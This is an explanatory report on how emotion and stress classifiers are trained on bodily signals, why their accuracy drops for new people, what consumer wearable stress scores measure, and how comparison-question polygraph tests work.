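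The opposing camps agree on several points that matter for emotion recognition. Both accept that emotional episodes change the body, often substantially, that these changes help people to act, and that the same emotion can look different in different situations. Kreibig has to divide emotions into subtypes to find consistent patterns in the data, Levenson expects results to depend on how an experimenter provokes the emotion, and Barrett treats the variation as the main finding. Neither side thinks that one measure is enough. Stemmler, who firmly believes in distinct patterns, insists on recording many measures together because each of them takes part in several patterns.

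## How emotion classifiers are trained and why their accuracy falls on new people

WESAD, one of the best-known public datasets for training emotion classifiers, contains labelled recordings from 15 people who wore wrist and chest sensors in a laboratory. They read neutral text as a baseline, watched funny clips, meditated, and took the Trier Social Stress Test, in which they gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of an audience. Hagos and Aryal trained a model on WESAD that distinguished the baseline, amusement and stress conditions with 99 percent accuracy in people whose data was not used in training. Yet classifiers tested on new people in everyday life can do no better than guessing. Much of the gap comes from how researchers label recordings, divide them between training and testing, and score the results.

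### From a recording to a prediction

The WESAD wristband measures electrodermal activity (EDA) four times a second and records pulse, skin temperature and movement. Researchers cut such recordings into windows, and each window becomes one example for the classifier. Hagos and Aryal used windows of 2.5 seconds, about three heartbeats at rest. *Take it Personally* (Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski, 2026) used ten seconds, and *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) divided real-life recordings into hourly segments. No length suits every emotion, and Kunc and colleagues acknowledge that ten seconds may not capture how a response develops. Short windows can also make a dataset look bigger than it is. WESAD's more than 5 million sensor samples come from only 15 people.

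Researchers then clean the signals, because movement and poor skin contact distort them. Singh and colleagues ran automatic detectors for these distortions over 19 public datasets. The pulse detector flagged about 92 percent of the WESAD wrist data and all of the data in four other datasets. Even so, models using only the WESAD pulse data identified its four conditions far more often than chance. Either the detector was too strict, or the distortions helped the models tell the conditions apart, perhaps because people move more while giving a speech than while reading.

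People also differ in resting pulse and in how much they sweat, so researchers often rescale each person's data. Singh and colleagues set a person's lowest value on each feature to 0 and the highest to 1. This makes people easier to compare, but it requires recordings of each person in several states. An officer who has just met a traveller does not know the traveller's range. A test that uses this scaling is therefore easier than the officer's task, even if the classifier was not trained on data from the people tested.

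Researchers then turn the recordings into inputs for the classifier. Singh and colleagues calculated 15 features of EDA, such as the number and average height of the sweat responses, and 36 features of the pulse, most of them measures of heart rate variability. A neural network can instead learn its own representation from the raw signal. Because labelled recordings are scarce, some researchers first train the network on unlabelled signal, for example by making it predict the next stretch of a recording from the previous one. After this self-supervised learning, they use the labelled recordings only to train the final step, from representation to emotion.

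During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the mismatch between its outputs and the labels. The labels are the model's only information about what anyone felt, so it learns to use whatever in the recordings best predicts them.

### What the labels record

The WESAD labels record which task a person was doing. To compare WESAD with other datasets, Singh and colleagues translated its four conditions into arousal and valence:

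| Condition | Arousal label | Valence label |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reading | Low | Negative |
| Funny clips | High | Positive |
| Stress test | High | Negative |
| Meditation | Low | Positive |

The researchers labeled the reading as negative because volunteers may have been anxious about what was coming. They were guessing, and a volunteer who enjoyed the quiet would still get the negative label.

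Each combination of labels belongs to exactly one condition, so a classifier that returns "low arousal, positive valence" has identified the meditation. Singh and colleagues report that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished the four conditions with 98.75 percent accuracy from EDA alone. That is impressive for recognising four activities, but it is much weaker evidence that the model recognised four feelings, because the activities affect the body apart from any emotion they cause. The meditation used guided breathing, which changes the heart's rhythm, and the stress test requires speech. If a volunteer found the clips dull and the speech exhilarating, an accurate description of those feelings would count as an error.

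The problem is more obvious in other *FEEL* datasets. In one, Singh and colleagues labelled running, jumping and lifting a chair as negative valence, with high arousal for the first two and low arousal for the third. In part of another, they labelled cycling at up to 85 revolutions a minute as positive valence and faster cycling as negative. A "valence" classifier could succeed on the cycling recordings by estimating pedalling speed.

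Self-reports at least come from the person who had the feeling, but they are hard to match to the right stretch of signal. In DAPPER, a five-day study of daily life, participants reported their emotions several times a day. Singh and colleagues paired each report with the signals from two hours before the prompt until 15 minutes after it. Someone who was furious for five minutes of that period and calm for the rest would contribute mostly calm data labelled as angry.

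Researchers also have to convert the answers into categories. ADARP, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, asked about anxiety, stress and feeling overwhelmed. Singh and colleagues labelled anxiety as high arousal, but stress and feeling overwhelmed as low arousal "to balance the dataset". In WESAD, they had labelled stress as high arousal. A classifier trained on both datasets would therefore learn from contradictory labels for stress.

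The way a person uses a rating scale can also change. Kunc and colleagues give the example of someone who rates finding five dollars in the street as completely positive, and later gives the same rating to winning the lottery.

Expert ratings can track changes in stress and emotion from moment to moment. In ForDigitStress, 40 people took part in simulated online job interviews, and two trained psychologists annotated both frame by frame. Their good agreement shows that the ratings were reliable. But an observer can only rate what is visible or what the participant has disclosed, so an applicant who panics while looking composed may receive the wrong label.

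Singh and colleagues conclude that models trained on expert labels transfer well to data with other kinds of label. However, only one of the 19 datasets, ForDigitStress, had expert labels, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of those labels from that of its interviews or equipment.

### Leakage and leave-one-subject-out testing

To estimate a classifier's accuracy, researchers hold back some of the data for testing. The simplest method is to assign windows at random, but this puts neighbouring windows from the same person into both the training and test sets. If consecutive windows overlap by half, a test window can share half of its data with a training window. Even without overlap, a person's pulse may hardly change from one ten-second window to the next. The classifier can then match a test window to a near-copy in its training data and repeat the label. Kunc and colleagues warn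 that this problem, called leakage, can inflate performance.

Leakage can also occur through a person's identity. Suppose Ana reports an intense emotion in 90 of her 100 windows, and Ben in 10 of his 100. A model that recognises whose pulse it is, and always labels Ana's windows "intense" and Ben's "not intense", will be right 90 percent of the time on a random split. But it has learned nothing about emotion and has no basis for labelling a third person's windows. In the real data that Kunc and colleagues collected, the share of "intense" answers also varied widely between participants.

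Leave-one-subject-out testing prevents both kinds of leakage. Researchers train the classifier on everyone except one person, test it on that person, repeat this for each participant, and average the results. This matches real use, where a new user's data was not in the training set.

Leave-one-subject-out testing keeps the test person out of the training data, but the tasks can still be the same. Hagos and Aryal used it to get their 99 percent on WESAD, so leakage between people does not explain that result. But each new person had done the same reading, watched the same kind of clips and taken the same stress test as the people in the training data. The model also received data from wrist and chest motion sensors, so differences in movement between the tasks could have helped it.

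Hagos and Aryal's results on a second dataset, EmoWear, are harder to dismiss. The dataset covers 48 people who watched video clips and rated their own arousal and valence. Hagos and Aryal classified the ratings of people not seen in training with 91.8 percent accuracy for arousal and 90.0 percent for valence. On the same dataset, Singh and colleagues got 54.1 percent for arousal and 62.3 percent for valence with a random forest that used wrist EDA.

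The two teams used different sensors, windows and models, and any of these might account for the gap. It is also possible, as in the experiments by Stephens and colleagues, that the more accurate model learned to recognise the clips. Leaving one person out of the training data does not prevent this, because the data would still include other people's reactions to the same clips, and most people may have rated a clip similarly. Testing the model on a person and a clip that were both absent from its training data would show how much this matters.

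### Detecting intense emotion in daily life

Kunc and colleagues avoided shared stimuli by giving 48 people smartwatches to wear in daily life for four weeks. From 22 of them, they collected about 2.2 million unlabelled ten-second windows of pulse data, or more than 6,000 hours. They pretrained a network on these windows to predict later parts of the signal from earlier ones and to match slightly distorted copies of the same window. The data for the emotion test came from another 24 people, who were not included in the pretraining.

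The team scored the results with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. In the letters used earlier, where *a* stands for true positives, *b* for false positives and *c* for false negatives:

F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

They calculated macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A model cannot get a high macro F1 by ignoring one of the classes.

Before turning to emotion, they checked that the network had learned something useful about the pulse. In a separate experiment, 11 people did seven activities, from sitting still to running at 9 kilometres an hour. The pretrained model identified the activities of new people with a macro F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.14 for random guessing and 0.59 for the same network without pretraining. In the daily-life data, it distinguished moving from sitting still with a score of 0.88, against 0.49 for guessing.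 The team had made this second task easier by discarding ambiguous windows, about three in ten. Still, the network had clearly extracted information from the pulse that applied to new people.

For the emotion test, the watch wearers reported whether they had felt an intense emotion a given number of minutes earlier. The 24 people gave 3,066 usable answers, 1,475 of them "yes". In leave-one-subject-out testing, the models scored between 0.45 and 0.48, compared with 0.46 for random guessing. The highest score came from a network whose signal-processing layers had random, untrained weights, so pretraining on thousands of hours of other people's pulse data had not helped.

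Kunc and colleagues then examined whether data from the same person would help. They used the first 30 percent of each person's days for training, the next 20 percent for tuning and the remaining half for testing. Splitting by whole days kept neighbouring windows apart. The results for the pretrained network were:

| Data used to train the emotion classifier | Macro F1 on the person's later days |
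|---|---|
| Other people only | 0.44 |
| Other people and the person's own earlier days | 0.46 |
| The person's own earlier days only | 0.54 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 0.49 |

The test days were the same in each case, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.54 is a better estimate of how much personal data helps than a random split would give. The personal models did significantly better than guessing (*p* = 0.012), but 0.54 is still a poor score. Pretraining again made no difference to their score.

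Personal models may also have done better partly because they learned how each person usually answers. A program that always gives the same answer cannot exceed a macro F1 of 0.50 if both answers occur in the test. The baseline of this kind averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so it must have exceeded 0.50 for some people. Those people probably gave only one kind of answer during the test days, and a personal model could score well on them without detecting emotion from the pulse.

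The way the team collected the labels may have made the task unusually hard. An earlier classifier monitored each wearer's body and sent a questionnaire when it detected signs of intense emotion, and the team sent other questionnaires at random. This approach produced over 37 percent more reports of emotion than random prompts would have. When a wearer answered "no" to a questionnaire triggered this way by the classifier, the classifier had raised a false alarm, so the "no" examples included moments that resembled intense emotion. Such moments are harder to distinguish from actual intense emotion than ordinary moments are.

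The study shows that a representation good enough to recognise activities in new people can be useless for recognising their emotions. It does not prove that the pulse contains no general information about emotion, because it used one dataset, one type of network and no motion data in the emotion models.

### FEEL and the transfer score of 0.79

*FEEL* seems to support a more optimistic conclusion. Singh and colleagues compared 16 models on 19 datasets of EDA and pulse recordings. Two were conventional classifiers, four were neural networks using calculated features, and three were neural networks using the raw signal. The other seven were versions of CLSP, a model trained on other recordings to match bodily signals with people's written descriptions of their feelings. One version was tested without further training, and the others were trained further on different amounts of data from the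 dataset being tested.

The 114 comparisons covered 19 datasets, two tasks (arousal and valence) and three combinations of signals. A version of CLSP came first in 71 of them, while networks trained on the raw signal came first in only 3. This suggests that starting with well-chosen features or a pretrained model helps when datasets are small and noisy.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on one group of datasets and tested them on another. Their best model trained on real-life data and tested on laboratory data reached an F1 of 0.79, for valence. Oddly, models trained on real-life data did much worse on other real-life data, with a best F1 of about 0.41. The figures are not directly comparable, because the first is the best of nine models and the second is the best of two.

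#### What the score means

*FEEL* and the paper by Kunc and colleagues also used different versions of F1. In the detailed results of Singh and colleagues, the model with an F1 of 0.79 had an accuracy of 67.0 percent. With two classes, macro F1 cannot be higher than accuracy, so this F1 must count only one class. Another of their models was right 75.7 percent of the time on a dataset of university classes but had an F1 of zero, because all of its correct answers were in the class left out of the score.

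Single-class F1 rewards a model for always giving the same answer. Suppose a share *p* of the recordings belongs to the counted class, and a program assigns every recording to it. Its sensitivity is 1 and its positive predictive value is *p*, so:

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

If 65 percent of the test recordings were in the counted class (*p* = 0.65), a program that ignored the signals would score 0.79, matching the best transfer score.

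The published accuracy makes it possible to work out what the real model did, assuming that the accuracy and the F1 describe the same pooled recordings. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are shares of all recordings, with *d* the true negatives, the errors *b* + *c* add up to 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. Then:

0.79 = 2*a* / (2*a* + 0.33), so *a* = 0.62

*d* = 0.67 − 0.62 = 0.05

The model's correct answers were nearly all in one class. If that class made up 65 percent of the recordings, the model correctly classified 95 percent of the recordings in it but only about 14 percent of the others. Its F1 for the other class would be about 0.23 and its macro F1 roughly 0.51, compared with about 0.49 for random guessing on the same mix.

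The true value of *p* is uncertain. Singh and colleagues list the class counts for each dataset and put *p* at about 0.53 for the 11 laboratory datasets together. But a model can't correctly place 62 percent of all recordings in the counted class if only about 53 percent belong there. The test must have used a different mix of recordings, or the team must have averaged the scores in some other way. Either way, 0.79 is not good evidence that emotion recognition transfers from real life to the laboratory.

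The same check applies to individual datasets, where the class counts agree better with the reported scores. The table compares the best F1 in some of the highest-scoring cases with the approximate F1 of a program that always chooses the counted class.

| Dataset and task | Share in counted class | Best reported F1 | Always choosing that class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD, valence | 50% | 0.98 | 0.67 |
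| ForDigitStress, arousal from EDA | 86% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| DAPPER, valence | 90% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| MOCAS, valence | 82% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| EmoWear, valence | 66% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Singh and colleagues attribute the strong valence result on DAPPER to timely self-reports. They attribute the one on MOCAS, in which people monitored security cameras, to valence being easy to report. Class imbalance is a simpler explanation for both. On WESAD, however, the classes are balanced, and the model did far better than it could have by always giving the same answer.

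Accuracy also shows that little transferred between some of the groups. Singh and colleagues trained nine models on EDA from datasets with self-reported labels and tested them on datasets with stimulus labels. Every model's accuracy was between 46 and 51 percent for both arousal and valence, although the best F1 score was 0.63.

#### Reconciling the two studies

When scored the same way, the two studies mostly agree. The transfer result of 0.79 in *FEEL* corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.51, close to the scores Kunc and colleagues obtained for emotion in new people. Both studies had clear successes when the labels recorded what people were doing. Kunc and colleagues could recognise seven physical activities in people the model had never seen, and Singh and colleagues could recognise the four WESAD tasks. The same activity affected different bodies in similar ways. In the daily-life emotion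 test, the label recorded only what a person remembered feeling, and people who gave the same answer might have been arguing, celebrating or watching football.

This is also to be expected if one emotion can involve many bodily states, as one side of the dispute over distinct bodily patterns holds, because a model would then need training examples of the relevant states. Personal data might help because one person's situations and reactions recur. But the lack of a common pattern is only one possible explanation, since poor labels and a noisy pulse signal would produce the same failure.

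A meta-analysis of EDA studies by D'Amelio and colleagues found that classifiers predict arousal better than valence, which fits the evidence that sweat responses rise in both pleasant and unpleasant states. The *FEEL* averages for EDA are nearly equal, at 0.68 for arousal and 0.66 for valence, but they are a poor test of the difference because each average mixes datasets with very different class balances.

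### Differences between groups of people

A classifier's average accuracy across participants can hide a group for whom it works badly. This can happen when a sensor records some people's signals poorly. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the pulse signal degraded, so their results do not apply to people with obesity. They also caution that optical sensors can perform differently on darker skin, but they did not measure how much skin tone affected the emotion classifier's errors. They recommend adding sensors that do not rely on light, such as EDA sensors.

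Small samples make differences between the sexes hard to detect. WESAD has 12 men and 3 women, so a classifier that fails for one woman fails for a third of the women. ADARP has the opposite imbalance, with 10 women among its 11 participants.

Singh and colleagues combined several datasets to compare men with women, and people aged 18 to 25 with people over 25. Arousal models trained on one sex and tested on the other had F1 scores of about 0.50 to 0.56, similar to those of models trained and tested on the same sex. Valence models scored higher on the opposite sex (0.69 to 0.71) than on the sex they were trained on (0.47 to 0.55). The age groups showed a similar pattern, and the team concluded that the bodily signs of valence transfer well between groups.

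The detailed results of Singh and colleagues suggest that the scoring again explains why men's data surprisingly seemed a better guide to women's emotions than women's data. For valence from EDA, the best model trained on men had an F1 of 0.71 on women, compared with 0.55 for the best model trained on women. Their accuracies were much closer, at 58.9 and 55.5 percent. The team also tried nine models across the sexes but only two within each sex. These figures do not show whether emotion classifiers are biased against either sex. Sensitivity and specificity for each group, from the same model, would be more informative. The age comparison is also weak evidence about old people, because its older group starts in the mid-twenties.

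Training data can also leave out people with health conditions. Kunc and colleagues studied healthy people of one nationality and excluded those with cardiovascular disease or mental health disorders, because illness and medication can change both the heart's baseline activity and a person's emotional reactions. They advise people with these conditions not to use emotion recognition systems trained on healthy volunteers.

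## What wearable stress scores measure

Consumer smartwatches and sensor rings now infer stress from bodily signals. A Garmin watch, for example, gives its wearer a stress score from 0 to 100 throughout the day. Firstbeat's *Stress and Recovery Analysis Method Based on 24-hour Heart Rate Variability* (2014), a white paper from the company that developed the algorithm, notes that "stress" can mean the demands on a person, the body's response to them, or the person's sense of whether they can cope.

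On an understaffed hospital ward, the demand is the number of patients, the bodily response includes a nurse's faster pulse, and the felt state is the nurse's feeling of being overwhelmed. These often occur together, but not always. An experienced nurse may handle an emergency with a racing heart and no distress, and another may dread the next shift while lying still with a slow pulse. A stress score uses only the bodily response, so it can indicate demands or feelings only if they change the body consistently.

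### The fast and slow responses

The body responds to stress at two speeds. Within seconds, sympathetic nerves speed up the heart, activate the sweat glands and narrow the blood vessels in the hands, while the parasympathetic influence on the heart weakens. In the slower, hormonal response, the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol in saliva usually peaks 20 to 40 minutes after the stress begins, when the person may already feel calm again. Cortisol levels also follow a strong daily rhythm, so interpreting a sample requires knowing when it was taken.

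The two responses are related, but not closely. Firstbeat cites a study of hospital workers in which cortisol after waking correlated at 0.40 to 0.50 with the company's measures of stress and relaxation during sleep. Cortisol therefore accounted for only 16 to 25 percent of the variation in those measures.

Cortisol is also a poor guide to how stressed people feel. *Acute psychosocial stress* (Campbell and Ehlert, 2012) reviewed 49 studies that used the Trier Social Stress Test, the speech and arithmetic task also used in WESAD. The test reliably provokes a bodily response, but only about a quarter of the studies found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress. Counting significant results probably understates the connection, because a small study can easily miss a real one. Campbell and Ehlert suggest that differences between people and in how the studies measured responses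 contributed to the mismatch.

The size of the bodily response may not show how severe the stressor was. In *Focusing attention on biological markers of acute stressor intensity*, Armario, Labad and Nadal conclude that most bodily changes that an emotional stressor provokes do not reflect the stressor's intensity.

Physical stress is much easier to detect than psychological stress. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (2026), a deliberately small laboratory study, hard cycling caused large, rapid changes in heart rate and electrodermal activity. Models that used only wearable signals had a sensitivity above 83 percent for physical stress and about 50 percent for psychological states. They misclassified half of the psychological stress episodes as rest.

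### Calculating heart rate variability

Consumer stress scores depend heavily on heart rate variability. Parasympathetic nerves can change the heart's timing from one beat to the next, so differences between successive intervals can be used to estimate the nerves' influence. According to *Biomarkers of stress across biological systems*, acute stress typically reduces this variability temporarily.

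A common measure is the root mean square of successive differences, or RMSSD. For *n* intervals between beats, *I*₁ to *I*ₙ, in milliseconds:

RMSSD = √{[(*I*₂ − *I*₁)² + (*I*₃ − *I*₂)² + … + (*I*ₙ − *I*ₙ₋₁)²] / (*n* − 1)}

Suppose a watch records five intervals of 840, 880, 830, 870 and 840 milliseconds. The calculation is:

Differences: 40, −50, 40, −30

Squares: 1,600 + 2,500 + 1,600 + 900 = 6,600

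Mean of the squares: 6,600 / 4 = 1,650

RMSSD = √1,650 ≈ 41 milliseconds

Intervals of 850, 860, 845, 855 and 850 milliseconds have the same average, which is about 70 beats a minute, but their RMSSD is only about 11 milliseconds. A stress algorithm could therefore give the two recordings very different scores even though their average heart rate is the same.

RMSSD is also sensitive to errors in detecting beats. If the watch places the beat between the second and third intervals of the first recording 60 milliseconds too late, the intervals become 840, 940, 770, 870 and 840, and RMSSD rises from 41 to 112. One error affects RMSSD far less in a five-minute recording with about 350 beats, but frequent errors can hide a real change.

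### From heartbeats to a stress score

Firstbeat's method starts with the wearer's age, sex, height, weight and usual activity level, which it uses to estimate the person's maximum heart rate and oxygen consumption. Software corrects missed and false beats, calculates RMSSD and other measures of variability, and estimates breathing and oxygen consumption from the same heartbeats. It then divides the recording into stretches in which the body's state seems steady, and classifies each by elimination:

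1. If estimated oxygen consumption is at least 20 percent of the wearer's maximum, the stretch is physical activity.
2. If the body is still settling down after exertion, it is recovery from physical activity.
3. If heart rate is low for that person and variability is high and even, it is recovery.
4. If heart rate is raised, variability is below the person's resting level, and breathing is slow relative to heart rate, it is stress.
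5. If none of these applies, or if more than 75 percent of the data is faulty, the state is unrecognised.

None of these steps uses the wearer's feelings. Firstbeat defines stress as a state in which sympathetic activity dominates, whether the cause is pleasant or unpleasant. Among the possible causes, it lists work and fear, but also excitement, coffee, digestion, dehydration, a sauna and a hangover.

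The method does not measure sympathetic dominance directly either. RMSSD mainly reflects parasympathetic activity, so a weaker parasympathetic influence can look like a stronger sympathetic influence.

The resulting category is very broad. In a Firstbeat database of about 51,000 days of recordings from 20,000 people, the stress category took up 51 percent of an average 24 hours. It took up 52 percent on workdays and 49 percent on days off, a difference of about 43 minutes. A measure of how demanding people find their jobs should probably have shown a larger gap, even though days off can be stressful too.

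#### What the makers disclose

Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* labels scores of 0 to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium and 76 to 100 as high. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* says the two branches of the nervous system are about equally active at a score of 25. Neither Garmin nor Firstbeat explains how the software weighs its inputs to calculate a score. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) say in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* that the white paper has too little detail to reproduce the score.

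They also found a break in the distribution of Garmin scores at 25, with about 57 percent of all scores at or below that value. They speculate that the makers may have wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed, in which case the score partly reflects a decision about user experience.

Garmin watches do not calculate stress during physical activity, so a run does not count as stress. But a nurse hurrying between patients may also get no score during the hardest part of a shift. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* cautions that posture and time of day may still affect the remaining readings.

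The makers are fairly open about the scores' limits. Garmin tells users that the data does not show why their stress is high, and that a first date can raise it. Oura goes further and writes that its product "can't detect psychological stress". Its ring combines heart rate, heart rate variability, movement and skin temperature, and compares them with the wearer's own baseline.

Evidence that the scores are accurate is harder to find. Oura's *Daytime Stress*, a help page updated in October 2026, mentions internal studies that compared Oura's results with those of other companies' products, and surveys that compared them with users' own estimates, but it gives no figures for either. Agreement with another company's stress score would not show that either score tracks felt stress.

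Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress* describes deliberately putting people under stress, including with a surprise maths test, to train a feature that uses heart rate, skin temperature and sweat. This links the signals to a known source of stress, but people's bodies may respond differently to a maths test than to an argument or a heavy workload.

### Comparisons with self-reports

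The study by Siepe and colleagues is the most informative field test of the Garmin score. Students at Dutch institutions wore Garmin watches for 85 days and answered short phone questionnaires four times a day, rating statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The team compared each answer with the average watch reading from 15 minutes before the prompt to 15 minutes after it.

The analysis separated changes within a person from differences between people, which matters because one student's 3 may be another's 5. The table shows how the watch readings changed when the same student answered one point higher than usual. In the standardised results, 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean the two measures rise and fall together.

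| Watch reading | Students | Statement | Change per extra point | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress score (0–100) | 730 | "I feel stressed right now" | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
| Body battery (0–100) | 781 | "I feel tired right now" | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| Hours of sleep | 709 | "Last night, I slept well" | +20 minutes | 0.26 |

A change from the lowest to the highest stress rating corresponds to a rise of only about 3 points in the Garmin score (6 × 0.49), while the score was about 23 points higher at the evening prompt than at the morning one. In a model without time of day, self-reported stress explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in the score.

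The relationship also differed between students. The individual slopes had a standard deviation of 1.29 around the average of 0.49. Under the model's assumption that the slopes are normally distributed, about 35 percent of students had a negative slope, meaning their Garmin score tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

Some of the mismatch may come from the self-reports. The students' average stress rating was only 2.4, which left little variation to detect, and a single question cannot cover every kind of stress. The study also excluded people with moderate to severe depression, and much of the sensor data was missing. But faulty watches and careless answers cannot easily explain the whole result, because the same students and watches produced a much stronger relationship for sleep. The relationship for stress also stayed weak across 15 ways of matching the readings to the questionnaires,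 with slopes from 0.17 to 0.67.

In a Leiden University (2025) press release, Eiko Fried, who worked on the study, objected to the habit of calling wearable data "objective" because the data contain measurement errors and gaps. The word describes a pulse recording better than it describes a stress score derived from that recording.

#### Other field studies

Excitement may account for some high scores. *Are you stressed or just excited?* compared Garmin scores with the moods that 95 Dutch university students reported five times a day for 28 days. Scores were related to positive moods of moderate and high intensity but not to negative moods, and they were lower when students felt calm or relaxed. The paper calls the name "Stress Score" misleading.

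Studies that use heart rate variability instead of a manufacturer's stress score tend to find that variability is slightly lower when people report more stress. Takezawa, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Daily Stress and Heart Rate Variability Among Mindfulness Meditation Practitioners*, collected 4,557 stress reports from 90 people over three weeks. The participants were 19 meditators, 32 runners and 39 people who did neither regularly. RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, was 2.24 milliseconds lower when people reported higher stress, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.26 to 3.97. One member of the team works for Garmin.

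That drop is small compared with the effects of other influences. The typical RMSSD was 42 milliseconds in the control group and 47 in the runners, and meditating raised it by 4.68 milliseconds, about twice the difference associated with stress. The meditators reported less stress than the control group in a questionnaire, but their RMSSD over the three weeks was no higher. Little can therefore be inferred about one person's feelings from a low reading without a good deal of other information.

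Noise from optical sensors is probably not the only problem. *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors* describes a chest-strap study by Kim and colleagues in which higher felt stress predicted a drop in heart rate variability within ten minutes. This supports a real connection between felt stress and variability, but the relationship is often small, according to the paper's summary of the field.

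More complex models have not clearly solved the problem. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of everyday life and found possible data leakage in 19. Two studies reported perfect accuracy but had only 10 and 17 participants. Larger studies usually did worse. In a study of 657 office workers with Garmin watches, for example, the model explained about 2 percent of the variation. An exception was a study of 757 people that reported an F1 of 0.85, but it was among those with possible leakage.

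Many papers also reuse the same data. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools* (Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students, and about half used WESAD, a dataset with 15 participants.

### Bodily load as a defence of the scores

The makers could accept all of these results and reasonably reply that the scores measure physiological load, which people do not always feel. Siepe and colleagues cite a study by Guan and colleagues in which heart rate and Garmin stress scores rose after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The body was probably responding to the vaccine, so a questionnaire about side effects would have missed a real change.

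Similarly, Firstbeat describes studies in which its measure of overnight recovery fell after long or intense exercise. *Resting Heart Rate Variability Measured by Consumer Wearables* describes resting RMSSD as an increasingly recognised indicator of general health that is sensitive to strain.

A mismatch between a stress score and felt stress does not show that the score measures bodily load. To test whether it does, researchers need independent evidence of the load, such as a known amount of exercise or alcohol, or a confirmed infection. Oura tells users who feel fine that their bodies may still be under stress. That may be true, but if every mismatch counts as hidden bodily stress, how users feel can never be evidence that the score is wrong.

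The defence best supports comparing a person's readings with their own past readings under similar conditions. A runner whose overnight variability has fallen for several days might take an easier day. Someone might notice that drinking alcohol in the evening raises their heart rate during sleep. Overnight readings also avoid much of the movement and conversation that distort daytime scores. Longer-term features suit this purpose better than a single afternoon reading. The Miami Herald describes one from Oura that combines 31 days of data on sleep, temperature, heart activity and recovery.

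The defence does not justify using the score instead of asking people how they feel. A therapist could not tell from the score whether a patient was well or failing to cope. An employer could not use it to show that a job was causing distress, because coffee, a cold or an exciting evening could produce the same reading. Siepe and colleagues suggest that the score might still help to predict mental health problems because it contains different information from self-reports. That would need a separate test, with later mental health as the outcome.

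### Fatigue and drowsiness

Fatigue can also mean a demand, a bodily state or a feeling, which makes Garmin's "body battery" score, supposed to represent the body's energy reserves, hard to interpret. In the study by Siepe and colleagues, a change from the lowest to the highest tiredness rating corresponded to a drop of about 9 points, while the score was 38 points lower in the evening than in the morning. Most people are more tired at the end of the day, but much of that could have been predicted from the time of day alone.

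Drowsiness detection is easier to validate because the main danger of drowsiness is a failure to respond, which researchers can observe. In a psychomotor vigilance test, a person watches a screen, often for ten minutes, and presses a button whenever a signal appears. Researchers typically count responses slower than half a second as lapses. They can keep volunteers awake overnight and check whether a detector's readings rise as lapses become more frequent. They can also test in a driving simulator whether the readings predict drifting out of lane. Neither check depends on the volunteers' own sense of how sleepy they are, which Chandler warns can be wrong.

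A camera can also measure eyelid closure, a visible part of falling asleep. PERCLOS is the percentage of time that the eyelids are at least 80 percent closed. If a driver's eyelids are that far closed for a total of 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 9/60, or 15 percent. Fifteen blinks in a minute, each closing the eyes that far for a tenth of a second, would give only 2.5 percent. Prolonged closure is dangerous whatever its cause, because a driver with closed eyes cannot see the road.

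Eye closure is still an imperfect measure of drowsiness. Sunglasses can block the camera, bright light makes people squint, and a sleepy driver may stare ahead with open eyes and fail to react. Someone exhausted by a day of difficult decisions may not be drowsy. The EU AI Act also distinguishes fatigue from emotion, but calling a pulse-based score "fatigue" does not make it as valid as a measure based on eye closure or reaction time. Its maker would have to show that it predicts lapses better than the time of day and the hours since the person last slept.

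## What polygraphs and newer lie detectors can establish

An innocent suspect has good reason to be nervous during a polygraph test, because failing could lead to an arrest. The National Research Council found that no bodily response is unique to lying, so an examiner can mistake this nervousness for deception. In *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, Ben-Shakhar (2012) adds that direct questions about the crime strongly arouse both honest and deceptive suspects in police investigations.

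People are also bad at detecting lies unaided. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) puts their accuracy at about 54 percent and reports that police officers do no better. Polygraph examiners compare a person's reactions to different questions in the same session, rather than looking for one particular "lie response". This removes some of the effect of differences between people, such as a naturally fast pulse. What the comparison can establish depends on the questions.

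### The comparison question test

Suppose police suspect Marta of stealing a ring. In a comparison question test, the most common kind of polygraph test, the examiner attaches sensors that record her breathing, electrodermal activity and relative blood pressure, and often the blood flow in a finger. The examiner then asks the same series of questions several times. About three are relevant questions, such as "Did you take the ring?", and about three are comparison questions, such as "Before this year, did you ever take something that wasn't yours?"

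Examiners design comparison questions so that nearly everyone will lie, or at least feel unsure, when answering. In the "probable-lie" version, the examiner leads Marta to deny ever taking anything and assumes the denial is false. In the "directed-lie" version, the examiner tells her to lie. Honts and Reavy, in *The comparison question polygraph test*, compared the two versions in a mock-crime experiment with 250 paid volunteers. Experiments of this kind have generally found no significant difference in accuracy.

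The examiner scores the test by comparing Marta's reactions to relevant and comparison questions, one signal at a time. On a common seven-point scale, a much larger reaction to the relevant question scores −3, a much larger reaction to the comparison question scores +3, and equal reactions score 0. The examiner then adds up the scores. If the cut-offs are −6 and +6, a total of −8 would mean "deceptive", +8 would mean "truthful" and +2 would be inconclusive.

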